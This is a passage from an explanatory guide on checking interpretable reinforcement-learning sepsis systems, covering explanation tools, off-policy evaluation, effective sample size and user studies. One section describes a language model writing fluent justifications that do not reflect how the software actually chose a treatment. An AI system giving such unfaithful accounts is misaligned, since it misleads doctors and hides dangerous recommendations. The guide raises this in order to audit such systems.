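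A doctor might notice that the two survivors were much younger than the woman or had a different infection, but is less likely to notice a bias that all ten cases share. If doctors withheld the drug from some patients for reasons they never recorded, reading the records one by one won't reveal that bias.

Reward decomposition splits an action value into the different things the system tries to achieve. The developer learns a separate value for each part of the reward, and the parts add up to the total. The system in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* has a reward suited to this. It loses a point if the patient dies within 48 hours, and gains 0.3 for a mean arterial pressure above 65, 0.3 for an oxygen saturation above 94 per cent and 0.2 for a lactate below 2. With invented values for a single step, a decomposition might look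 like this:

| Option | Death within 48 hours | Pressure | Oxygen | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | −0.20 | +0.27 | +0.18 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Fluid | −0.15 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.24 |

The vasopressor scores higher because it is more likely to raise the pressure reading above 65, even though the system predicts a higher risk of death with it. A doctor who saw only the total scores would miss this. Decomposing the reward doesn't help with the AI Clinician, because its reward has only one part, survival.

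### What would change it?

To find a counterfactual, the software tries changing one or more measurements in the recorded state, discards impossible changes, such as a younger age, and keeps the smallest change that alters the recommendation. In an interactive tool, the doctor can name the action she would have preferred, lock some measurements or enter a change herself. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning, so a supplier may be using one designed for single predictions.

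A doctor can find the planted fault most directly by raising the lactate herself. An automatic search might never show it to her, because clearing the lungs may count as a smaller change than raising the lactate. The size of each change depends on how the supplier scaled the measurements against one another, so the hospital should ask about the scaling.

A counterfactual can also mislead when the system sorts patients into groups, as the AI Clinician does. A change in lactate has no effect until it moves the patient into another group, so a doctor who raises the value from 3 to 4 and sees the same recommended dose could wrongly conclude that the system ignores lactate. If she instead enters a lactate of 10 and leaves everything else normal, she may have described a patient who has never existed, and the policy's recommendation will then be very unreliable.

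### How does it behave in general?

A policy summary shows a small selection of states or trajectories that is meant to represent the whole policy. Software often selects them by importance, which it can measure as the difference between the value of the best action and the average value of all actions:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a)

With the two options listed for each of the woman's three decisions, hour 4 scores 20 − 12 = 8, hour 0 scores 58 − 54 = 4 and hour 8 scores 40 − 38.5 = 1.5. A summary with room for two states would leave out hour 8, where the system recommends stopping the vasopressor abruptly. Because the ranking uses the policy's own values, a policy that wrongly assigns similar values to different doses for some group of patients will produce a summary that omits those patients. The hospital should add cases that its own doctors consider important.

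Decision-tree distillation turns the policy into a set of readable rules. The developer runs the policy on many states, records its action in each and trains a decision tree to reproduce those actions. The tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether the pressure is below 65, and ends in an action. The tree's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy.

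In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles distilled sepsis policies into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998. They also raised the policy's agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906, but they did this before distillation, by training the original network to imitate clinicians. Even with a fidelity of 0.998, a tree can differ from the policy in 20 of 10,000 decisions. These differences would matter far more if they all involved patients in severe shock than if they were scattered at random. The hospital should therefore ask for fidelity by severity of illness, measured on patients whose records the developer did not use to build the tree.

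### PolicyExplainer

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) presented PolicyExplainer in *Why?*. The tool answers three kinds of question from people who don't know reinforcement learning, using a decision tree trained on a list of states and the action the policy takes in each.

When the user asks why the policy takes an action in some state, the software follows that state through the tree and displays the conditions along its path. When the user asks why the policy doesn't take another action, the software finds the most similar state in which it does and displays the conditions for both states. When the user asks when the policy takes an action, the software finds the end points of the tree with that action and displays the conditions for the three that cover the most states.

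The "when" answer would be useful to a manager, but it lists only three end points, which could hide the planted fault. Patients with a lactate above 5 are a minority, so the end point that gives them a low dose may be too small to make the list. A hospital could ask the supplier to let users list every end point, or sort them by how sick the patients are.

The interface has eight linked panels. Two bar charts show how often the policy takes each action and what rewards it gets. A map places similar states close together and colours them by action, and another panel ranks states by the importance measure described above. The remaining four show the measurements in selected states, the trajectory from a chosen state, the value of each available action, and the answers to the user's questions. The user clicks the recommended action to ask why, drags from it to another action to ask why not,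 and clicks an action's icon to ask when.

Mishra and colleagues had the complete list of states the tree had to explain, so they could let it fit its training data as closely as possible. It matched the policy in at least 99 per cent of states. For their HIV example, they reduced a continuous range of possible patients to the 568 most important states. The AI Clinician, with 750 states, is small enough for the same approach. A system that works directly on continuous measurements will keep encountering states that were not on the list, and a tree fitted this closely may describe them wrongly.

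In the first evaluation, ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an interface that gave its explanations as text. Each student used both, in varying order, and worked through nine explanations with each. The explanations concerned a simulated taxi that collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The students told the administrator when they thought they understood an explanation, and later rated the explanations on a seven-point scale.

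Students rated PolicyExplainer much better than the text for ease of understanding, trust and mental effort. They spent about 40 seconds on its "why" answers, compared with 98 seconds on the text, but the times aren't a fair comparison because some students gave up on the text. The text was also very long, and only PolicyExplainer let students consult other panels for help. More importantly, nobody tested whether the students who said they understood were right.

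The students then explored PolicyExplainer freely for ten minutes. In one example, a robot that can carry two boxes fetches them one at a time. Users can learn from a "why not" question that the policy picks up a box only when the robot is empty-handed. All ten students found this example the most interesting. It comes close to a planted fault, but the students had no set task, and Mishra and colleagues did not count how many worked out the cause.

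For the second evaluation, Mishra and colleagues worked over several weeks with three researchers who study HIV and vaccines. The main example was a simulated treatment policy that chooses whether to give no drugs, one of two drug types, or both. It bases the choice on six measurements, including infected cells, free virus and immune response. Someone who knew the interface operated it while the researcher decided what to look at and talked through what they saw.

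All three researchers found the tool easier to use than the text version, and two said the question-and-answer format helped them think through other options. One noticed clusters of similar states with the same treatment and took them as a sign that the policy had learned to treat similar patients alike. That may be so, but a policy that is consistently wrong would produce the same clusters. One expert suggested replacing the action values with confidence values, which makes sense because an action value doesn't show how uncertain it is.

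The hospital can't learn from these sessions whether a doctor could use such a tool alone, because someone else was operating the tool. The researchers also didn't have to find a known error. Their comments are most useful as suggestions for the design, which Mishra and colleagues had based on earlier papers and the views of three reinforcement-learning experts.

### ASQ-IT

PolicyExplainer's "when" answers describe single states, but some faults show up only over time. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) presented a tool that lets users search for sequences of behaviour, and tested it on a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The software first records many drives and labels every moment with simple facts, such as the car's lane and whether another car is in front. The user then chooses from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should stay the same or change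 in between. The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries.

The software translates each query into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A sepsis version could search for patients with a high lactate whose pressure stays low until the system cuts the vasopressor:

(high lactate ∧ low pressure) ∧ X(low pressure U dose cut)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The software reads each recorded sequence until it reaches the end of a match, then reads backwards to find its start, and plays the clip. This query would find the planted fault if the library held a suitable case.

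Amitai and colleagues chose menus after early participants typed requests that were too ambiguous for the software, such as a request to see a simulated frog take its time before a jump. They then asked 40 members of the public to match queries with clips or descriptions, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants got roughly 90 per cent right on four of the six questions, and did better than guessing on all six. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. In the sepsis query that condition is "pressure stays low", and a doctor who overlooked it could mistake a sensible dose reduction for a dangerous one.

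The second study used a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the fault. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, a policy summary that offered 40 clips in order of importance. Everyone first watched two clips of the fault and suggested a cause, then used their tool to check it.

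Four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact cause of the car's misbehavior by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. Three HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one, and all five complained that they had no control over which clips they saw. ASQ-IT users could instead search for the suspected cause, then search for cases where only half of it was present and see whether the car still misbehaved.

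A difference of this size could easily be chance with 13 people, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. One ASQ-IT user also grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Even so, the researchers had people look for a known fault, which is what the hospital needs to test, and scored their answers against the truth.

ASQ-IT would be harder to use for sepsis because it needs recordings of the policy in action, and hospital records show what doctors did. A developer could display the policy's recommendation at each point in an old record, but the patient's next state would still reflect the doctor's treatment. A search that finds no examples of a behavior is also weak evidence that the policy never behaves that way, since the recordings may not include the relevant patients. COOL-MC, which applies formal verification to trained policies, addresses this gap in coverage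 by checking the states that a model of the environment can reach.

### What happens next?

A doctor may also want to know how the patient is likely to respond to the recommended treatment. A second model can predict the patient's next state from the present state and the recommended dose. The policy then recommends a dose for the predicted state, and the two steps repeat. In an interactive tool, the doctor could enter a different first dose and compare the two predicted paths. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate.

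A predicted trajectory can make a bad recommendation look good, because the predictor learns from the same records as the policy. If those records make vasopressors look deadly, the policy may recommend a low dose and the predictor may predict that the patient will do better on that dose.

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, combined such a predictor with a policy that accepts a doctor's goals. They used the records of 19,633 patients with sepsis. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. During training, it receives a patient's history, the final outcome and the severity scores from the next four-hour step, and learns to predict the dose the clinicians gave. In use, the software sets the outcome to survival, and the doctor enters the scores she wants the patient to reach next.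 She can set separate targets for the circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver, blood and other systems.

This lets a doctor express a priority, such as protecting the kidneys, that the AI Clinician's recommendations would not reflect. But the network has learned which doses went with those scores in past patients, not which doses caused them. If patients who needed little vasopressor tended to improve, asking for a large improvement could produce a low recommended dose, even for a patient who needs much more.

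Abdul Rahman and colleagues tested the system by simulating ten steps (40 hours) of treatment and comparing the predicted severity at the end. It averaged 40.31 points, where lower is better, compared with 40.38 for a version without severity targets and 40.50 for a network that only imitated clinicians. These differences are tiny, and the scores come from the researchers' own predictor. The version without targets did better for the sickest patients, which the researchers attribute to the small number of such cases. A simple rule chose the targets, so the results don't show what would happen if doctors set them.

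The system also produces a relevance map, which highlights the time steps and targets that contributed most to a dose. In one example, the liver target stood out, and a doctor could reasonably ask why it should affect a vasopressor dose. The calculation sets negative contributions to zero, so the map can't show what counted against the recommendation.

*ClinSDT* (2026) presents a newer sepsis system of the same family, whose target is the total improvement in the patient's severity score. In tests on old records, the software took each patient's target from what later happened to that patient, which a doctor at the bedside wouldn't know. Before relying on such results, the hospital should ask the supplier to repeat the tests with targets that doctors choose in advance.

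### When a language model writes the reason

Charts and rules take time to read, so some developers now have a language model write the explanation in ordinary sentences. The *Attention-Based* sepsis system does this, and it shows how a well-written explanation can differ from the real reason for a recommendation. Its reinforcement-learning agent proposes a treatment, but if either of two other models gives fluid or vasopressor a high enough probability, the system recommends that treatment instead. The language model then receives the patient's state, the chosen treatment and some relevant medical text, and writes a justification.

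None of those three inputs shows which model made the choice. Suppose one of the other models recommends a vasopressor for the woman at hour 4 because doctors usually gave one to similar patients. The language model may write that she needs the drug because her blood pressure is low and her lungs are wet. That reasoning is medically sound, but the software didn't use it to reach its recommendation. If the software had chosen fluid, the language model could have written an equally convincing paragraph about her low blood pressure.

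The danger is greatest when the recommendation is wrong. If the woman's lactate rose to 7 and the planted fault cut her dose, the language model might explain that a low dose reduces the risk of an abnormal heart rhythm. That is true of vasopressors in general, but here it would make a dangerous recommendation look cautious. An importance chart might at least leave the doctor puzzled enough to look further.

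Language models have safer uses in these tools. Amitai and colleagues suggest using one to turn a typed question into an ASQ-IT query. The user could then check the query in the menus before running it. A language model could also put a computed explanation into words, as long as the doctor can open the original numbers beside the text.

Conversation may also help people ask for a second explanation when the first isn't enough. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that lets users follow up an explanation by asking for more detail, an alternative or a check against another method. After a counterfactual, for example, a user could ask to see similar past cases. The chatbot was tested with 54 people who played the part of loan applicants. The 29 who could ask for more detail were generally more satisfied than the 25 who could not, but they spent an average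 of 18 minutes with the chatbot instead of about 13. Few intensive-care doctors have that long to decide on a dose. Wijekoon and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

### Policies that people can read directly

All these tools add an explanation to a policy that people can't read, and the explanation can be wrong even when the policy is right. A developer can avoid that problem by making the policy itself a short set of rules. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, argue for this approach in sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. They train decision trees to predict what doctors do for each type of patient, then recommend the most common treatment for that type. The explanation is faithful to the policy because the same tree serves as both.

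Such a policy is also easier to evaluate on old records because many past patients received the treatment it recommends. Matsson and colleagues measured this by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients an estimate is based on. For sepsis, their simplest policy had an effective sample size of 64, out of 2,297 patients in the test data. Four reinforcement-learning policies had between 1.7 and 19.3. A policy that picked treatments at random had the best estimated outcome, 97.9 on a scale from −100 to +100, but its effective sample size was 1.6, which is too small for the estimate to be reliable.

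A policy that follows the majority can't discover a better treatment that few doctors use, and it repeats any bad habit that most doctors share. The policy's estimated value was 74.1, compared with 71.6 for what doctors actually did. The difference amounts to little more than one percentage point of survival, and the estimates varied enough between test runs that the true difference could be zero.

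Matsson and colleagues also tried taking the two or three most common treatments and choosing the one with the best past outcomes. The estimated value rose to 80.7 with two treatments and 85.3 with three, but the effective sample size fell to 15.5 and 6.9. This version is also more sensitive to unrecorded reasons for treatment.

Decision trees can miss patterns that a more flexible model would find. In predicting doctors' sepsis treatment, a standard tree scored 86.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while a neural network that used the full patient history scored 88.1. This gap is small, but it may be larger in other diseases. A tree with hundreds of branches is also hard to read, so the hospital should test whether its doctors and managers can find a fault planted in one.

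Before paying for a complex policy and a tool to explain it, the hospital can ask the supplier to compare that policy with a simple tree on the same patients. If the complex policy's advantage is small, or depends on only a few past cases, the hospital has good reason to prefer the tree.

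## Checking the explanations and the claimed benefit against the data

An analyst with access to the software and a set of old patient records can check whether the explanations match what the policy does, and whether the records support the supplier's claim that the recommended doses would save lives. The hospital has to do these checks before it recruits doctors for the user study, because if the explanations are wrong and doctors follow them anyway, the study will only have measured how persuasive the tool is.

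The analyst must be able to send any patient state to the policy and get its recommendation back, which a demonstration screen may not allow. The hospital also needs records that the supplier did not use to build the policy or its explanations.

### Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, because each one is a factual claim about the software. Suppose the tool's counterfactual is that the woman with pneumonia would get half the vasopressor if her lactate were 6. The analyst enters a lactate of 6 into the policy itself and sees whether the dose halves. The dose may not halve, for example because the tool searched a simplified copy of the policy. The analyst then tries smaller changes in lactate. If the dose already halves at 5.1, the tool did not find the smallest change that halves it. Finally, the analyst counts how many real patients resemble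 the altered state. If there are none, the counterfactual may be useless to a doctor even if it is true of the software.

A similar method works for feature importance. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, suggest changing a policy's inputs and checking whether the recommendation changes as expected. To test a feature-importance chart, the analyst can take 1,000 patient states, replace the top-ranked measurement in each with a typical value, and count how often the dose changes, then repeat the test with a measurement picked at random. If the dose changes in 400 states in the first run and 60 in the second, the result supports the ranking, but if it changes in about 200 both times, the ranking is no better than a random pick. When measurements normally move together, as systolic and mean blood pressure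 do, the analyst should change them together to avoid testing the policy on patients who can't exist.

The analyst can also run the tool on a policy whose reasons are already known. In an afternoon, a developer can write a policy that uses only blood pressure and lactate. If the chart shows a long bar for age, the explanation is wrong, because the policy doesn't use age. The analyst can also scramble the weights in the real policy's network, which makes its recommendations nonsense. If the charts still look the same, they don't depend on the policy.

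A chart can also accurately describe something other than the doses. The AI Clinician's developers trained random forests, large collections of decision trees, to predict whether doctors gave a drug and whether the system would have recommended it. They ranked the measurements by how much each one helped the prediction. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that such a ranking covers all patients at once and gives no reason for any individual dose. The developers conceded this in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). The forests also predicted only whether a patient should get the drug, regardless of the dose, so a hospital using them would miss a planted fault that halves the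 vasopressor dose without stopping the drug.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the charts for the doctors and for the system should look almost the same, and that the differences came from randomness in the forests. Komorowski and colleagues correctly answered that the charts should differ because the two sets of decisions differ. The supplier can still easily test the concern about randomness by refitting the forests with a different random seed. If the ranking changes, readers should not draw conclusions from it.

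### When a tree is right at most steps

A distilled decision tree needs a different test because staff will use it over a patient's whole stay. If a tree matches the policy at 90 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches a complete ten-step trajectory is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about 65 patients in 100 would get at least one wrong explanation. In the AI Clinician's data, trajectories averaged about 14 steps, and at that length the chance falls to 23 per cent. The trees that Lan and colleagues distilled, with a fidelity of at least 0.998, would match about 97 per cent of 14-step trajectories on the same assumption.

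Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a tree that is wrong about a patient at one step will often be wrong about the same patient at the next. Suppose 100 patients have ten steps each, and all 100 errors fall on ten of them. The tree then matches 90 whole trajectories, compared with about 35 if the errors were independent, but its explanations for the other ten patients are wrong at every step. The hospital should therefore ask for the share of whole trajectories that match, as well as fidelity by severity of illness.

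Evaluators should also compare the tree's fidelity with that of a trivial tree. If the policy recommends no vasopressor at 90 per cent of steps, a tree that always predicts "no vasopressor" has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Fidelity at the steps where the recommended dose changes is more informative.

Even a perfect explanation may describe a policy that came out the way it did by chance. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy from them. They repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original 26 per cent of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent. A tool that explained each of these policies faithfully would give a doctor a different set of reasons for each one.

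The AI Clinician sorts patients into clusters. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes how its developers learned a policy for each of 500 clusterings and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value. A hospital offered a system like this should ask how often the next-best policies recommended the same dose as the chosen one.

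### How many patients support the claimed benefit

The supplier's claim that its doses would save lives rests on off-policy evaluation. A common method gives each old trajectory an importance weight:

w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the patient received at step t, and sₜ is her state at that step. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose that action, the denominator is the probability that doctors would, and ∏ means that the fractions for all steps are multiplied. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of all patients' outcomes, each multiplied by that patient's weight.

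If a system always recommends a single action, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor's action matches and 0 when it doesn't, so one mismatch makes the whole weight zero. The weight for the woman with pneumonia becomes zero at hour 0, when her doctor gave a large volume of fluid against the system's advice. Her later treatment and her survival do not affect the estimate.

Suppose doctors choose the recommended action with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. A patient's full trajectory then matches the recommendations with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of the AI Clinician's 17,083 training patients, about 17 would remain, each with a weight of 1,024. One more death among the 17 would raise the estimated mortality by six percentage points. With 14 steps, about one patient would remain.

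The effective sample size puts a number on this loss. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 17 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 17. If one of them had ten times the weight of each of the others, it would be about 6, because that patient would dominate the average. Some researchers instead count the patients whose weight isn't zero, so the hospital should ask which definition a supplier has used.

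Real sepsis data resemble the invented case. Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with non-zero weights, meaning those whose treatment matched the learned policy throughout. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data did. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

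An evaluation can make doing nothing look like the best treatment if it keeps only the healthiest patients. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in the original evaluation of the AI Clinician, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, when scoring this policy, the method discards every patient who received a drug, so the score covers only the healthiest. They added that the same effect could not explain their own system's score, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do and because doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

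The explanation of the no-drug result is convincing, but it also means that the method can rank an absurd policy above the doctors. The AI Clinician is a different policy, but that doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. Five per cent is also a low threshold, because if doctors choose the recommended action that rarely, one patient in 400 matches for two steps in a row.

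Fitted Q-evaluation instead learns a model of the action values under the new policy. It can use every patient's record, so its estimates vary less, but it must extrapolate to doses that doctors rarely gave. Riachi and colleagues also describe doubly robust methods, which use importance weights to correct such a model and so still depend on the effective sample size.

The choice of evaluation method can reverse the conclusion. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, evaluated a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. Fitted Q-evaluation put the policy's value at 0.390, compared with −0.051 for the clinicians. On the same patients, weighted importance sampling, which rescales the weights to steady the estimate, gave −0.475 for the policy and 0.283 for the clinicians. The second estimate had an effective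 sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and its confidence interval ran from −3.197 to 1.222, so it neither shows that the policy is harmful nor confirms the first estimate. The abstract includes only the favourable comparison, though it also includes a call for further off-policy evaluation.

A model's estimate of a policy's value can even be impossible. Gottesman and colleagues set a reward of +100 for survival and discounted it by 5 per cent per step, so a policy would score about 50 if every patient survived after a typical stay. Their model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70. The hospital should ask the supplier to convert any value into deaths per 100 patients, which makes such errors easy to spot.

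None of these methods corrects for reasons that doctors never recorded. The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, applies the idea to OVISS, a study of more than 14,000 patients in which a learned policy chose when to start vasopressin. The study projected 19 per cent lower odds of death, which corresponds to an E-value of 1.46, the figure the guide gives as an example. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of the recommended treatment and the chance of a good outcome by about half could explain the whole benefit. An experienced doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks might well be that strong.

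### Why patients do better where doctors agree with the system

The AI Clinician's developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system recommended. A graph of mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero. It is easy to read such a graph as proof that the system is right.

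Gottesman and colleagues drew the graph for their own sepsis policy and got the U-shaped curve. They got much the same shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even though the policy's advice is terrible.

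The random policy gives a similar curve because most vasopressor doses are small and a few are very large. Suppose the system can recommend 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A patient who received 0.9 is at least 0.7 away from every other option. A patient who received 0.05 is within 0.15 of every option except the highest. Almost regardless of what the policy recommends, the patients far from the recommendation are therefore mostly the sickest ones, who received the largest doses.

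Researchers still report such associations, though some now rightly warn that they may have other explanations. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a 2026 study of herbal prescriptions, found that remission was more common among patients whose care agreed with its policy, but notes that these patients may simply have been better managed.

The hospital should ask the supplier to repeat both the graph and the value estimate for some deliberately poor policies. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* used two suitable ones, a policy that chooses at random and one that gives every patient the most common treatment. For sepsis, the supplier should add a policy of never treating, because that policy has scored well before. The comparison has to include sample sizes, because Matsson and colleagues found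 that a random policy can score best when very few patients match it.

### What four-hour blocks do to the record

The calculations so far assume that the records show events in the right order. Developers usually divide the records into equal blocks of time, which can put an effect before its cause. In an example from Jeter and colleagues, a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour block. The average pressure for the block looks normal, so the system may learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and called it a first compromise with the available data.

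Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often processing the data reverses the order of a reading and the response to it. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for abnormal glucose readings that a doctor responded to by changing the dose. The typical delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. They then averaged the measurements over the time block before each action, a recommended way to keep a policy from using future data. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs of readings and dose changes, both fell into the same block. The processed record then showed the dose change as a response to the previous block's glucose, and the reading that had prompted the change as a result of it.

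To find out whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A competent but imperfect policy generated the training data by treating them at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They then trained three learning algorithms on the original timings and on versions resampled at ten minutes, two hours and four hours, and tested the resulting policies on new virtual patients.

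Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the resampled data did not detect this failure. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because the evaluation data contained the same false sequences as the training data. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original timings.

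This result came from a diabetes simulator with random gaps between decisions, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simple environment may exaggerate the damage. The size of the loss may differ in sepsis, but the same mechanism should apply because vasopressors act within minutes. Frost and colleagues also found that 43 of 50 studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare had used resampled data, so the hospital's supplier has probably done the same.

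The faithfulness tests won't detect this problem, because if the policy has learned to give vasopressors at normal blood pressure, an accurate explanation will show that. The analyst can compare a few dozen raw records with the processed versions and count the reversals. The supplier should then repeat its evaluation on the original timings.

### Finding the moments that drive an estimate

When an estimate depends on few patients, a doctor can look at the ones who matter most. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. A transition is one step in a patient's record, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the policy's estimated value v when the software removes that transition from the data:

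influence of transition j = |v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|

where v₋ⱼ is the estimate without it. Gottesman and colleagues flagged any transition with an influence above 5 per cent. If there are none, the estimate passes this check. If there are some, a clinician decides whether each shows a plausible response to treatment. If a flagged transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the recommended action, the policy can't be evaluated on those data, and no expert is needed to say so.

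The method was tested in a cancer simulator, where the true answer was known. With plenty of data, it flagged nothing, and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth. With less data, the estimate was 38 per cent off, and the method correctly reported a dead end. In two other datasets, it flagged transitions for a clinician to judge. These showed typical responses in the dataset where the error was 8 per cent, and came from extreme outliers in the one where it was 23 per cent.

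The next test used data from real intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Out of 6,863 transitions, the method flagged six. One of them alone changed the estimate by 29 per cent. It showed a sudden, untreated drop in pressure in a patient who was alert and passing normal amounts of urine. The intensive-care specialist who reviewed it thought the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. After the team replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, the method no longer flagged the transition. In another case, the specialist concluded that someone had recorded the wrong time for the fluids.

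The hospital could have its own specialists do this in an afternoon, provided the supplier can compute the influences. The specialists should see the hours before and after each transition, as the specialist did, and write down their verdicts before learning whether a correction would raise or lower the estimate. Otherwise they may find errors mostly in the cases that make the system look worse. Like any review of single cases, this won't reveal a bias that most of the records share.

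### What the tool should show about thin data

Doctors need to see the same weaknesses at the bedside. In an earlier example, the woman's estimated 60 per cent chance of survival on a moderate vasopressor was based on ten past patients, six of whom survived. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, and the 52 per cent estimated for more fluid lies well inside it. The tool should show the ten patients and the interval beside the recommendation. It should also state that the interval accounts only for chance variation, because unrecorded differences between patients could make the true uncertainty larger.

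Sometimes a tool should show no recommendation. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that advises only where similar patients received different treatments often enough to compare the treatments. The study found 19 such groups of patients from 102,844 time points. Everywhere else, the policy follows usual practice, which kept the effective sample size between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. For each group, clinicians could see the average measurements, what happened to blood pressure after each treatment, and which group the patients moved to next. The system chose only between fluids, vasopressors, both and neither. A system that also chose doses would have fewer comparable patients.

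A tool can also offer several well-supported options and let the doctor choose. When Matsson and colleagues let their sepsis policy choose among the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often doctors used them, the effective sample size rose from 64 to 629, but the estimated benefit over current practice stayed small.

The analyst can test the warnings by entering patients unlike any in the records, such as one with a lactate of 10 and otherwise normal measurements. The tool fails the test if it gives a confident dose recommendation for such a patient.

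### Results that should stop the evaluation

The hospital should set its limits before the supplier delivers any results. It can work out the minimum effective sample size from the claimed benefit. If about 20 per cent of patients die and the supplier claims to reduce this by four percentage points, the estimate needs a margin of error smaller than four points. That requires an effective sample size of roughly 400 patients, even if the hospital treats the current death rate as exactly known. The policies with effective sample sizes of 25 and 3.33 would fall far short.

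| Result | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The policy does not confirm the tool's counterfactuals, or the importance charts survive scrambling | Return the tool to the supplier, because doctors would be judging false statements |
| The tree's errors cluster in the sickest patients | Keep the tree away from managers until the supplier has repaired it |
| A random or never-treat policy scores as well as the supplier's | Disregard the claimed benefit, because the method can't tell good policies from bad ones |
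| The effective sample is below the limit, or two methods disagree about who does better | Treat the benefit as unknown and decline to go further on the present data |
| The benefit disappears on the original timings or after specialists correct a few records | Ask for a retrained policy and start the checks again |

A failure in one group of patients does not have to end the project. If the records support the policy in moderate sepsis but not in severe shock, the hospital can continue with the moderate cases, as long as the software gives no recommendations for other patients.

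## Watching experts work with the tool

Once the explanations pass the checks against the data, the hospital can have doctors try the tool. It should start by watching a few of them closely, because a score from a large test can show that doctors missed a bad dose but not where on the screen they went wrong. Two methods suit this stage. In a contextual inquiry, researchers follow people through their normal work and ask about it as it happens. In a think-aloud study, participants work through chosen cases with the tool and say what they are thinking.

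### Following the team on its rounds

The contextual inquiry comes first and is done without the tool. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues sent two researchers on the morning rounds of six intensive-care teams in four hospitals. The teams usually had four to ten members and saw five to ten patients in two hours. The researchers took notes on the discussions and asked questions when they could. Afterwards they interviewed clinicians for 10 to 20 minutes about the day's hardest cases. They showed no one an AI screen at this stage because they wanted open-ended ideas about what might help.

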